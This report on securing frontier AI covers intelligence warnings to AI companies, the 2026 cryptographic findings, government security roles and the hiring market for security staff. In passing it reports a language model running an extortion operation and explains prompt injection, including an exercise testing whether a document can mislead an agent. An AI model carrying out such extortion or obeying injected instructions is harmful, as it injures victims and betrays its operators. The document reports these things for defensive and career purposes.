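Background investigations also create records that hackers can target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen these records for 21.5 million people, including details of their finances and families. Kyzer (2026) writes in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that foreign intelligence services also exploit recruitment itself, and wants agencies to take this seriously without making it harder to attract talent.

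### Where a warning stalls

Good intelligence can be of little use to a company. For example, an NSA analyst might intercept a message suggesting that a foreign service has a helper on an AI company's infrastructure team.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The analyst writes a report | The details would reveal which messages the NSA can read, so the report is Top Secret |
| Officials prepare a version for the company | They remove the details that would have identified the helper |
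| An FBI or military investigator delivers it | Only two people at the company have clearances |
| The company investigates | The cleared staff can't tell the engineers who search the logs what to look for |
| The company reports what it found | The agency won't say whether the information was useful |

The second step removes most of the warning's usefulness. If investigators were told "A foreign service has recruited someone on your infrastructure team," they would have perhaps 60 people to check. When that becomes "Foreign services are interested in your infrastructure," they can only do what they should have been doing already.

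The company would rather remove the suspect the same day, but agencies have good reasons for caution. If the company abruptly dismisses the suspect, the foreign service may realise that someone is reading its messages and stop using that channel. The FBI may also want to leave the suspect in place for a while to identify the officer who recruited them.

If officials take four weeks to agree on the wording of a warning, a thief copying a weights file at only 1 megabyte a second may finish before the warning arrives.

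Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the help is often one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. Both can be right, because an investigator can do useful work by briefing a company and collecting its logs while the executive still learns nothing about who is attacking.

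A more basic problem is that a warning may never leave the government, as the Nvidia case suggests. US officials suspect that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, shared information with Beijing. She had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South-East Asia. Officials briefed President Trump about a year before the story became public, but he took no action, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026). Nobody has proved that she was a spy or that Beijing gained anything, and China called the allegations baseless.

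Nvidia's board opened its investigation only after the press reports, and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's security. Newsroom America does not report whether any agency had warned Nvidia by then. A counterintelligence expert quoted in AlterNet's *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (2026) wondered why the FBI and CIA had not stopped the relationship.

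Officials may also find it hard to investigate a company this powerful. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly called a senior Commerce Department official to ask whether the department's export-control bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), after the call the bureau's staff faced limits on investigating Megaspeed and had to send all their requests to Nvidia through that official. The order of events doesn't prove that the call caused the limits. The Justice Department later asked the bureau to pause its case, which prosecutors sometimes do to protect their own investigation.

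Companies can avoid some of these problems by warning each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together to stop Chinese copying of their models, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. They don't need clearances to compare suspicious accounts. But each company sees only what happens on its own systems, and they still depend on intelligence agencies to learn what hostile states are planning.

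### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In 2026 the most important warnings went from companies to the government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

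The administration and the companies had been talking since the summer. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

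Accounts differ on how far the companies had got. Mehta writes that officials revealed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. The joint statement is closer to VandeHei's version and describes weaknesses that are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had a commercial reason to sound reassuring. But they also announced that they would move their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which they would be unlikely to do for a minor flaw.

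On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics from older methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported the call, and that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations to assume that anything using two of the most common older methods could be at risk. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

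The combination confused people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrency prices plunged, shares in security companies soared, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. The companies and the administration then issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm things down. In his statement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord.

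The episode gives a fair idea of what these government jobs involve. Mathematicians have to judge whether a claimed weakness is real. Other officials need to estimate how soon a hostile state could find it, decide which companies to brief first, and write a warning that makes organisations act without helping attackers. The secret held for months, which suggests the early work went well, but the public warning went less well.

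One fear among intelligence officials, VandeHei wrote, was that China could steal the two AI companies' research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because an idea for attacking a cipher, like other insights, takes up too little data. Both companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods, but reportedly neither company's security was above SL3.

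The companies and the NSA disagree about how much secrecy helps. The joint statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the NSA was meanwhile considering tighter restrictions. A pause gives defenders more time only if rivals are well behind, and the NSA can probably judge that better than the companies can. But a pause also delays defenders in learning about the next weakness.

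The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects and breaks codes, and a secret weakness could help it read other countries' messages. In this case it urged everyone to replace the vulnerable methods, which will eventually reduce its access to those messages. That counts in its favour, although nobody outside the agency can check whether it withheld anything.

### Pay, staffing and authority

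Low pay is the clearest disadvantage of government jobs. In 2025 the main US civil service pay scale had a ceiling of $195,200, even for very experienced specialists in expensive cities. That year Anthropic commonly advertised salaries above $300,000 for experienced security engineers, not counting shares. Over three years, the difference between such a salary and the federal ceiling is at least $314,000. The Department of Homeland Security can pay some cybersecurity specialists more under a separate system. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is very high for the civil service but well below what a frontier company pays.

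CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, roughly 1,000 people, while Anthropic's security team has grown many times over since 2022. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, according to Nextgov. Nevo's proposal would give the agency several new duties, including staff screening, access-control guidance and test facilities for AI hardware, but it would need to rebuild its workforce before it could do them well.

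*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes Chinese economic espionage as a system that combines hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. ITIF also judged that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect and disrupt this theft just as Beijing increased its efforts. ITIF supports a tougher policy on China, so it had some reason to emphasise this weakness, but McMaster's testimony eight months later supports the same conclusion.

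Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, far more than any AI company employs in security, though presumably only a small fraction of them deal with AI. NSA officers can also use classified tools and information that no private employer could provide.

The authority of company and government jobs is harder to compare. A security engineer can fix a weakness at one company within a week, whereas a government officer may spend a year writing advice that companies are free to ignore. But if the government holds back a dangerous model because of the officer's findings, or bases a legal requirement on them, the officer's work can affect every developer. The officer also depends on political decisions. In the Nvidia case, intelligence officials briefed the president on their conclusion, and apparently no action followed.

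AI companies also value government experience, as several former officials have found. A few years in government can therefore make sense for someone early in their career, even at lower pay. The wait and the lost salary are harder to justify for an expert who already knows how a frontier company trains its models, unless the agency has a specific job that few other people could do.

### How much of the protection government should take on

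Nevo wants the government involved because he doubts that competing companies will spend enough on security on their own. A government can require the same protection from all of them, so that none falls behind its competitors by paying for it. According to Defense One, recent executive orders directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework, only a general direction to help safeguard it. David Feith's broader complaint, made for the Hudson Institute, is that the US government has recognised Chinese espionage for more than a decade and changed far too little.

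Nevo proposes a larger role for government agencies. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, with permission, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. They would also test what a dishonest employee could do with real credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. No commercial penetration tester can imitate a leading state so closely, and the results would replace much of the guesswork about which security level each company meets. Nevo also wants agencies to collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI, speed up clearances for key company staff and create an emergency channel for warnings. These changes would help at several of the points where warnings stall.

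One serious objection is that to attack the companies this thoroughly, the agencies would have to build up a detailed record of how to break into each one, which could be stolen. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals and foreign states soon used one of them in attacks that did billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

A government may also use its security powers for other purposes. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court to overturn the designation. IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that appeal judges recognised the possible financial harm to the company but were reluctant to manage how the department secures AI technology during a military conflict, and that they urged a quick final decision.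 Whoever is right about the law, a company in such a dispute will think carefully before giving the same department a list of its weaknesses.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. VandeHei compared the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, although he thought the government's handling of the cryptographic findings looked smart. A secret review may be the only safe way to discuss a dangerous capability. But if officials delay a model, outsiders can't tell whether they did so because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

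Alarm about spying can also lead to bad policy. In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang warned that the Nvidia allegations and local opposition to data centres are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign, and that the response should follow the evidence. Officials don't always distinguish between threats. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups of industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI, but added that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That sounds more like distillation than the theft of weights. Checking customers would do more to stop distillation than requiring clearances for a company's foreign researchers, some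 of whom would probably leave.

The case for more government involvement is strongest for tasks that companies can't do themselves: tracking foreign spies, passing on usable warnings and testing defences with a state's methods. The agencies that do this work need more staff who understand AI. There is also a good case for minimum security requirements, as long as companies can challenge them in court. Running a company's everyday security from Washington would be a mistake, because officials don't know the systems well enough and CISA, for one, is already short-staffed.

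## Why senior security staff are hard to hire

AI companies want people who have worked against foreign intelligence services, and many of those people learned the job in government. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives recruitment figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
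|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Ma describes these as hires, but Huxiu reports the same figures for Anthropic and OpenAI with a Chinese word that can mean either hires or vacancies. The salaries Revelio attaches to the jobs, mostly $200,000 to $500,000, suggest that it used at least some job adverts, because people rarely put their pay on a professional profile. Anthropic is finding people if the figures count hires, but it may not be if they count vacancies.

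The numbers are small. Anthropic's 136% increase over 2025 amounts to 19 people, and the three companies' total for 2026 is 71. By comparison, US employers advertised 235,786 cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2026, according to CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). CyberSN, a staffing firm, removes duplicate adverts and sorts the rest by the work they describe.

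Pay is high for the profession. The figures below come from Huxiu, except for the average, which is from the SANS Institute, a security training company, as quoted in IT Pro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*.

| Job | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI insider-risk investigator, early 2024 | $140,000–275,000 |
| OpenAI senior global security investigator, 2026 | $230,400–500,000, plus shares and bonus |
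| Anthropic threat-intelligence engineer, 2026 | $320,000–405,000 |
| AI security engineer, average across employers | About $185,000 |
| Head of security at a top company | $1–4 million, including shares |

The bottom of OpenAI's pay range rose by 65% in under three years and the top by 82%. Over the same period, the experience it asked for rose from three years to eight, so much of the pay increase may reflect hiring someone more senior. The last row is the least precise, since Huxiu doesn't say which companies it covers or whether these executives run computer security, physical security or both.

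### What "shortage" can mean

A company may struggle to hire because too few people have the skill, because too few skilled people will accept its terms, or because it fails to recognise people who could do the work. Each problem needs a different remedy. Higher pay can't quickly create someone with ten years' experience of Russian hackers, and a training course won't help if a badly designed screening process keeps rejecting good applicants.

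The main source for the claim that skilled people are scarce is Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs the consultancy Insite Risk Management. He told Reuters that "Demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience." Huxiu presented this as meaning that OpenAI and Anthropic still can't find people despite the money. But in the English version that Ma quotes, Falkenberg also said the AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent", which is close to the opposite. If Revelio's figures are hires, the two companies recruited 55 people by mid-November, compared with 23 in all of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't find people.

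Senior security staff are probably hard to hire because few people have the full combination of skills. Suppose that, of 10,000 experienced investigators, 20% hold a security clearance, 20% can write their own searches of security data and 15% have worked against state attackers. If these traits were unrelated, only 60 people would have all three, and dropping the clearance requirement would raise the number of candidates to 300. The real overlap would be larger, since an intelligence officer is likely to have both a clearance and experience with state attackers. Huxiu lists a clearance among the requirements for OpenAI's senior investigator but not for either of Anthropic's two comparable jobs.

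Ordinary employers blame a lack of money for skills shortages about as often as a lack of skilled candidates. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 people in the field. Asked why their teams lacked skills, 30% said they could not find people who had them, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them. A frontier AI company rarely has the last two problems. If candidates turn it down, the reason is more likely to be the location, the vetting or the company itself. The share of offers that candidates decline would test this directly, but companies don't publish it.

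Some evidence suggests that employers overlook qualified people. In ISC2's survey, 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers prioritized them. Similarly, 30% of professionals thought governance and compliance skills were in high demand, but those skills weren't in the managers' top five. The two groups answered somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

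Job titles are a simpler obstacle. The SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 postings in September and identified ten AI security roles. Employers advertised four under a recognisable title. Five were existing security jobs with added AI duties, and one was real work that no employer had yet named. A company that searches for the title "AI security engineer" will miss most people already doing the job.

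On this evidence, there is a shortage of investigators who know state attackers. Conventional security engineers can come from any large technology company, so employment terms and recognition probably matter more in hiring them than a skill shortage does.

### The wider market

For years ISC2 published an estimate of the global shortage of security workers, calculated by subtracting the number already working from the number that respondents said their organisations needed. It left the estimate out of its 2025 study because respondents had begun to rank missing skills above missing staff. The estimate also didn't measure how many jobs were open to applicants, since a manager who needs ten people may have the money to hire only two.

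Staffing has since improved a little. In 2025, 34% of respondents said they had the right number of staff, up from 30% a year earlier. But 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44%. SANS Institute's *The Real Crisis Is What Your Team Doesn't Know, Starting with AI* (2026) likewise found that 60% of organisations thought their teams lacked the right skills. ISC2 sells certifications and SANS sells courses, so both benefit from the view that skills are the problem. That doesn't make the view wrong, but it is a reason to check it against what employers are advertising.

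Employers are advertising fewer security jobs. CyberSN counted 26.4% fewer postings in January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and the total was the lowest in the four years its data cover. But 2025 was unusually busy, and the drop from 2024 was only about 4%.

Adverts for chief information security officers fell by 38.9% from their 2025 record, then rose by 19.5% between the second and third quarters. In *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026), CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, blamed turnover among other executives, because a search for a security chief tends to stall when the person who approved it leaves. She also thought some companies might have cut the post and then found they needed it.

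ISC2 found that 33% of respondents in cloud services reported security layoffs at their organisations, the highest share of any sector it listed. At organisations with more than 10,000 staff, 49% of respondents reported freezes on security hiring. Some very capable people must therefore have been looking for work, so an AI company hiring a security chief or a cloud security engineer should have had an easier year than most.

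AI security hiring is growing against this trend, but from a low base. Zorz reports that adverts for AI security engineers more than tripled, to about 2,400, or 1% of the total. Other counts differ a lot. Rob T. Lee of SANS found more than 2,500 openings on job platforms on a single day in March, according to Intelligent CISO (2026). *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reports that SANS's newer tracker shows businesses seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists. SANS read the adverts behind its September guide one by one, which probably weeded out many that merely mentioned AI. Most of these jobs involve protecting AI that ordinary businesses use rather than a frontier model's weights.

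### Junior applicants and senior vacancies

Companies may struggle to fill senior security posts even while graduates struggle to find work in the field. Only 9.5% of the jobs CyberSN counted were entry-level, and in defence, the largest category, the share was 7.3%. The share was much higher in compliance, at 24.1%, but that work is quite different from the engineering that frontier companies need.

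The AI Workforce Consortium, a group founded by Cisco, found the same imbalance across the G7 countries. Senior-titled security roles grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). The consortium calls this the "experience paradox", because employers want advanced AI skills even from beginners. In a related Cisco survey, 49% of employers said junior candidates lacked hands-on experience with AI agents, which few people can get without a job that uses them.

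AI tools are probably part of the reason senior security staff are hard to hire. Junior analysts traditionally learned by sorting through alerts, most of them false, and passing the interesting ones to someone senior. Software now does much of that sorting. The remaining work is judging whether the software was right, which takes someone who has seen real intrusions. According to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), Lee and SANS's chief executive, James Lyne, said at a conference in March that AI was mainly reducing entry-level jobs.

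Employers may be worsening their future shortage of senior staff by hiring fewer beginners. If an industry takes on 1,000 beginners a year and 10% of them leave the profession annually, about 430 remain after eight years, the experience OpenAI now asks of a senior investigator. If the industry halves its junior intake today, only about 215 of that year's group will remain. Each company has little reason to train more beginners, since it pays for the training and a competitor may hire them afterwards. In ISC2's survey, 23% of respondents had trouble keeping people with in-demand skills.

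Estimates of the demand for AI skills in security jobs differ. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports that the consortium, using data from Cornerstone and Indeed, found these skills in 28.5% of security adverts between October 2025 and March 2026, double the share a year earlier. CyberSN found AI terms in only 14.6% of American adverts from January to September 2026, slightly less than in 2025, although the share reached 20% in September. The two counts cover different countries and months and use different search terms, so there is reason for some caution about the claim that demand has doubled.

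AI also creates security work by helping attackers. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a July case where a language model ran an entire extortion operation after getting in through an unpatched service. In November, Reuters surveyed 16 security firms and found that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% in a year. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms had nobody free to help victims. The sample is small, and companies that sell protection have no reason to play down attacks. But firms lose revenue when they turn away clients, so their complaint about capacity is more believable than most.

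Whether AI reduces the need for senior people depends on which part of their work it speeds up. If an investigator at Anthropic spends six hours of a ten-hour case searching logs, and Claude cuts that to one, the investigator can handle twice as many cases. The other four hours, spent on interviews and decisions, then make up 80% of the job. The company needs fewer investigators for the same number of cases, but it needs each of them to be better at interviews and decisions, which take experience.

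### Why searches stall

Few commercial employers face state attackers, so there are few places to gain the experience these jobs require. Someone who has spent a career stopping ordinary fraud won't have the knowledge of a major hacking group that Anthropic asks of its threat-intelligence engineer. Huxiu goes too far, though, in arguing that a person can basically only gain the required experience inside intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Google and Microsoft have defended their own networks against states for many years, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton came from Google.

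AI developers compete for senior security staff with the companies that already employ them. Cloud providers need the same engineers, and banks need investigators who can handle a dishonest employee discreetly. Layoffs in cloud services have probably eased competition for general security engineers. Competition for counterintelligence staff has almost certainly increased, because Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all started recruiting from the same small group within a few years. ASML is also looking for an intelligence officer to work in Taiwan.

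A clearance requirement shrinks the group further. Every application needs a sponsor, so nobody can get a clearance in advance to become a better candidate. In practice, the requirement limits the job to people who work for the government or one of its contractors, or did recently. Many of them live around Washington, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Only 22.9% of the jobs CyberSN counted could be done remotely, and remote work is especially hard to justify for an investigator who may have to search a conference room for a recorder.

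Vetting slows hiring. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, as Constantin relayed, and it has good reason to, because people using false identities have already applied. But if one in ten of the remaining good candidates accepts another offer each month, a company that takes three months to vet them will lose 27%. The best candidates usually have the most offers, so the company may lose them first. Hurrying is also dangerous, because an impostor benefits most when a manager is desperate to fill the post.

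Even a patient company may have trouble telling who is good. If nothing was stolen in a given year, the security team may have been excellent or may have faced no serious attackers. Managers without a security background therefore judge candidates by years of service, degrees and famous former employers. The problem is worse with intelligence officers, because the best evidence of their skill is classified. A candidate who caught three spies and one who caught none may both be able to say only that they worked in "national security" for a decade.

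Senior candidates also consider how much authority and support an employer would give them. One recruiter of security executives told Huxiu's source that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. Diamond told Zorz that security roles need "executive champions, decision-makers, and budget approval." Someone who already earns well has good reason to stay in their current job rather than risk being blamed for a breach they had no power to prevent.

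Moral objections are the hardest cause to measure. ISC2's leading explanations for missing skills don't include objections to the employer, but its respondents mostly work at ordinary organisations and were explaining gaps in their own teams. Some candidates think frontier companies are building something too dangerous to help with. Others may not want to investigate colleagues, especially after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. These objections may be common among people who care about AI safety and rare among former FBI agents. If so, they would affect who takes the jobs more than how many stay unfilled. Concern about AI also attracts people to these jobs, and some of them would accept less money than a bank would pay.

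### What companies have tried

Higher pay is the easiest remedy for a rich company. Giving each of the 71 counterintelligence recruits an extra $100,000 would cost about $7 million a year, less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. That much extra pay could persuade people to move or accept more intrusive vetting.

Higher pay has a limited effect for the companies as a group while the number of experienced people stays fixed. If Anthropic outbids OpenAI for an investigator, Anthropic's models become safer but OpenAI's become less safe. If it outbids the FBI, where salaries are far lower, the country loses someone who could have warned every developer. Higher pay does more good when it attracts people whose skills are being wasted in their current jobs, and the layoffs at cloud companies mean there are probably some such people.

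Recruits from intelligence and law enforcement bring the experience that companies lack most. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security, according to Constantin. Such recruits know how foreign intelligence services approach their targets and whom to call at the FBI. They are less likely to know how a training cluster works or why a researcher might copy a terabyte of data at midnight, so they need to work with engineers.

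Famous appointments are weaker evidence of better security. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. A year later, Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to an advisory council. Board members and advisers can give advice and make introductions, but they don't do daily security work such as reading logs. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) suggests a commercial motive for such appointments, because former agency chiefs help AI companies win public contracts and reassure the administration. A company may want both security advice and commercial help, but its appointment of retired officials shouldn't count as a measure of its defences.

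Companies can also retrain engineers they already employ. These engineers know the systems, have passed the company's checks and have colleagues who can vouch for their work, so the company avoids most of the difficulty of judging a stranger. In ISC2's survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations were cross-training staff from outside security, and OpenAI has reassigned some of its engineers. This should work well for access controls or for isolating programs, where a good infrastructure engineer already has half the knowledge. It works less well for counterintelligence, and each transfer takes someone away from building products. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said they lacked the time or resources to train their security staff at all.

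Contractors are quicker to bring in than permanent staff. About a fifth of ISC2's respondents outsourced work to cover missing skills, and 17% hired temporary contractors. CyberSN found that contract work made up 9.2% of job adverts in 2026, up 1.4 percentage points, with the biggest rise in offensive security. Contractors suit that work because a test of a company's defences has a clear beginning and end, and an outsider may notice weaknesses that staff no longer see. McEvoy's *Why Data Centers Want James Bond–Style Security Consultants* reports that data centres are also buying specialist help, which makes sense for an operator that designs a secure building once and then runs it for years.

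Contractors are poorly suited to work that requires daily access to weights. It gives another company's employee the opportunity that insider-risk staff are trying to limit, and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April showed that the risk is real. Contractors may also be unavailable when a company needs them most. If many organisations are attacked at once, they will all call the same few firms, some of which are already refusing work. A frontier company can pay a retainer to keep a place in the queue, but it still needs enough staff of its own to manage the first days of a serious breach.

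Meta has tried hiring a whole team. In June its Superintelligence Labs recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, co-founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, along with other members of their staff, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). An employer can judge an existing team by its work together instead of guessing from interviews. Meta wanted them mainly for the security of AI agents, where research like theirs is directly useful, though it would be poor preparation for catching spies. Virtue AI had been selling its tools to other businesses, which may now have to find another supplier in the same tight market.

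## Moving into frontier AI security from conventional security

One way to get more people protecting frontier models is to recruit them from conventional security jobs, but most people in those jobs have never worked on an AI model. 80,000 Hours considers this a small obstacle. The central claim of its 2026 review is that a security professional can learn the necessary AI much faster than an AI specialist can become good at security. It advises experienced people to apply for jobs straight away.

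### Why AI may be easier to learn than security

According to 80,000 Hours, most of the AI knowledge these jobs need is conceptual, so people can learn it on their own or at work. The security problems are hard enough to challenge a world-class engineer. Security work also depends on a habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes time and practice.

The review adds that AI safety organisations have many people who understand AI and few with hands-on security experience. Early researchers on AI control (preventing harm from an AI that nobody fully trusts) overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, a long-established way of running untrusted programs in isolation. This is a good reason to hire security people, but it isn't evidence about how hard AI is to learn.

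The comparison is also uneven, because it matches a basic understanding of AI against professional skill in security. Someone could also learn the basic concepts of security in a few weeks, but would need years to become good at training frontier models. The claim is true only if security jobs at AI companies require expert security skills and no more than a basic understanding of AI.

Job adverts mostly support this. OpenAI wants its infrastructure security engineers to encrypt checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and control access to them. It asks for expertise in cloud platforms and experience of securing data centres, but not for a background in AI. Familiarity with AI security is only a "nice-to-have" even for OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, a job devoted to AI agents. Anthropic has been less consistent, listing knowledge of attacks such as data poisoning as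 optional for an application security engineer but expecting a manager in the same field to know about AI risks and how to reduce them.

The AI Security Bootcamp, a short training programme, has taught people from both AI and conventional security. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* offered AI researchers and engineers four weeks in London in 2025 on cryptography, networks, hardware and attacks on models. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* offered experienced security professionals a seven-day course in 2026. The difference in length fits the claim, but the second course may be shorter because people with senior jobs can rarely take a month off.

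Career histories also suggest that people can move from conventional security into frontier AI security. Clinton, for example, came from Google, and Mahairas came from the FBI. Anthropic says that some of its successful research fellows came from cybersecurity and that applicants need no previous machine-learning experience. But these examples leave out people who tried to move and failed, so they don't show how often such moves succeed.

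### Where the claim fails

For many security professionals, the hardest thing to learn is programming, rather than AI or security. Anthropic's senior security role calls for eight years of software engineering. Anthropic's *Security Teams*, a guide for candidates hosted outside the company's website, lists a coding test as the first step in the interview process for engineers, followed by system design, a presentation of a technical project, two days of virtual interviews and reference checks.

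The application security team at Anthropic uses Claude to search code for flaws, draft fixes and sort reports from outside researchers. The team wants people who can find a vulnerability "but would rather build the system that finds them all". Someone who has spent ten years configuring commercial products or writing policies could therefore fail the first interview, even after a couple of months learning how language models work.

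The claim is also weaker for research that combines machine learning with offensive security, which can require training models from scratch.

Finding a relevant job can also be difficult. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, the founder of the Australian company Mileva Security Labs writes that security professionals who become interested in AI mostly find jobs in governance and compliance or protecting ordinary businesses' AI. The founder sells a course on AI security, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, so the post deserves little weight alone. But SANS's survey of job adverts suggests much the same.

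The founder's career is a counterexample to 80,000 Hours' advice. The founder started in data science, moved into cybersecurity and became acting technical director of an AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA. An AI specialist can learn security on the job, given a few years and an employer willing to teach it.

### The AI knowledge a newcomer needs

During training, a program feeds text through the model and measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The program then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this a huge number of times. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, and the chips exchange results at every step. A security check that slows those exchanges slows the whole training run.

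A checkpoint contains a model's weights and the extra numbers needed to resume training. If a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights fill 2 terabytes. A common training method stores roughly another 12 bytes per weight, which brings the full checkpoint to about 14 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights, so a limit on outgoing data based on the size of the full checkpoint would be seven times too high.

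Running a trained model is called inference. The server loads the weights into its chips, processes the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. It keeps intermediate results from the conversation in the same memory as the weights, and usually handles many customers' requests together. An engineer who works on these servers has to protect the weights and keep each customer's data separate from the others'.

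Besides the main store and the chips' memory, copies of the weights may also sit on a server's local disk, in test systems and in backups. Locking down the main store achieves little if a testing team keeps an unprotected copy.

AI agents get their permissions from the software around the model. The model produces only text. When it needs to open a file, it writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program determines whether to carry it out, using a credential that someone has given the program. The model may ignore an instruction not to delete anything, but it can't delete files through a program whose credential doesn't allow it. Models also can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a document, which makes them vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection.

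The next table gives rough estimates of how long an engineer who already writes Python would need.

| Topic | Where to learn it | Exercise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Andrej Karpathy's free video lectures | Train a tiny language model, stop it and resume from a checkpoint | 20–30 |
| Inference | Documentation for vLLM, open-source software for running models | Run a small open-weight model and find out what fills the memory | 10–15 |
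| Where weights sit | RAND's study of model weights and Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 controls | List every copy the first two exercises created, and who could read it | 5–10 |
| Agent permissions | Documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools | Build an agent with two tools and test whether a document can mislead it | 15–20 |
| Attacks on models | Research papers on extraction and poisoning | Decide which attacks matter most for one imaginary company | 15–20 |

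The total is 65 to 95 hours, or about two to three months at eight hours a week. A seven-day course with nine hours of teaching a day would come to 63 hours, so the Singapore organisers seem to have made a similar estimate. Someone who can't yet program would probably need several more months.

### What carries over from each background

| Background | Likely role | What carries over | What to learn | Habit to change |
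|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud security | Infrastructure security engineer | Managing identities, networks and encryption keys | AI training clusters and how weights reach servers | Securing a system once and expecting it to stay the same |
| Detection and response | Detection or insider-threat engineer | Investigating alerts and containing intruders | What research and AI agents normally do | Treating all unusual activity as suspicious |
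| Penetration testing | Agent security engineer or internal attacker | Finding routes from one system to another | Prompt injection, and building lasting fixes | Stopping once the report is written |
| Hardware | Firmware or operating-system security engineer | Secure startup and checking a machine's state | AI chips and the links between them | Adding protection without measuring the effect on training speed |
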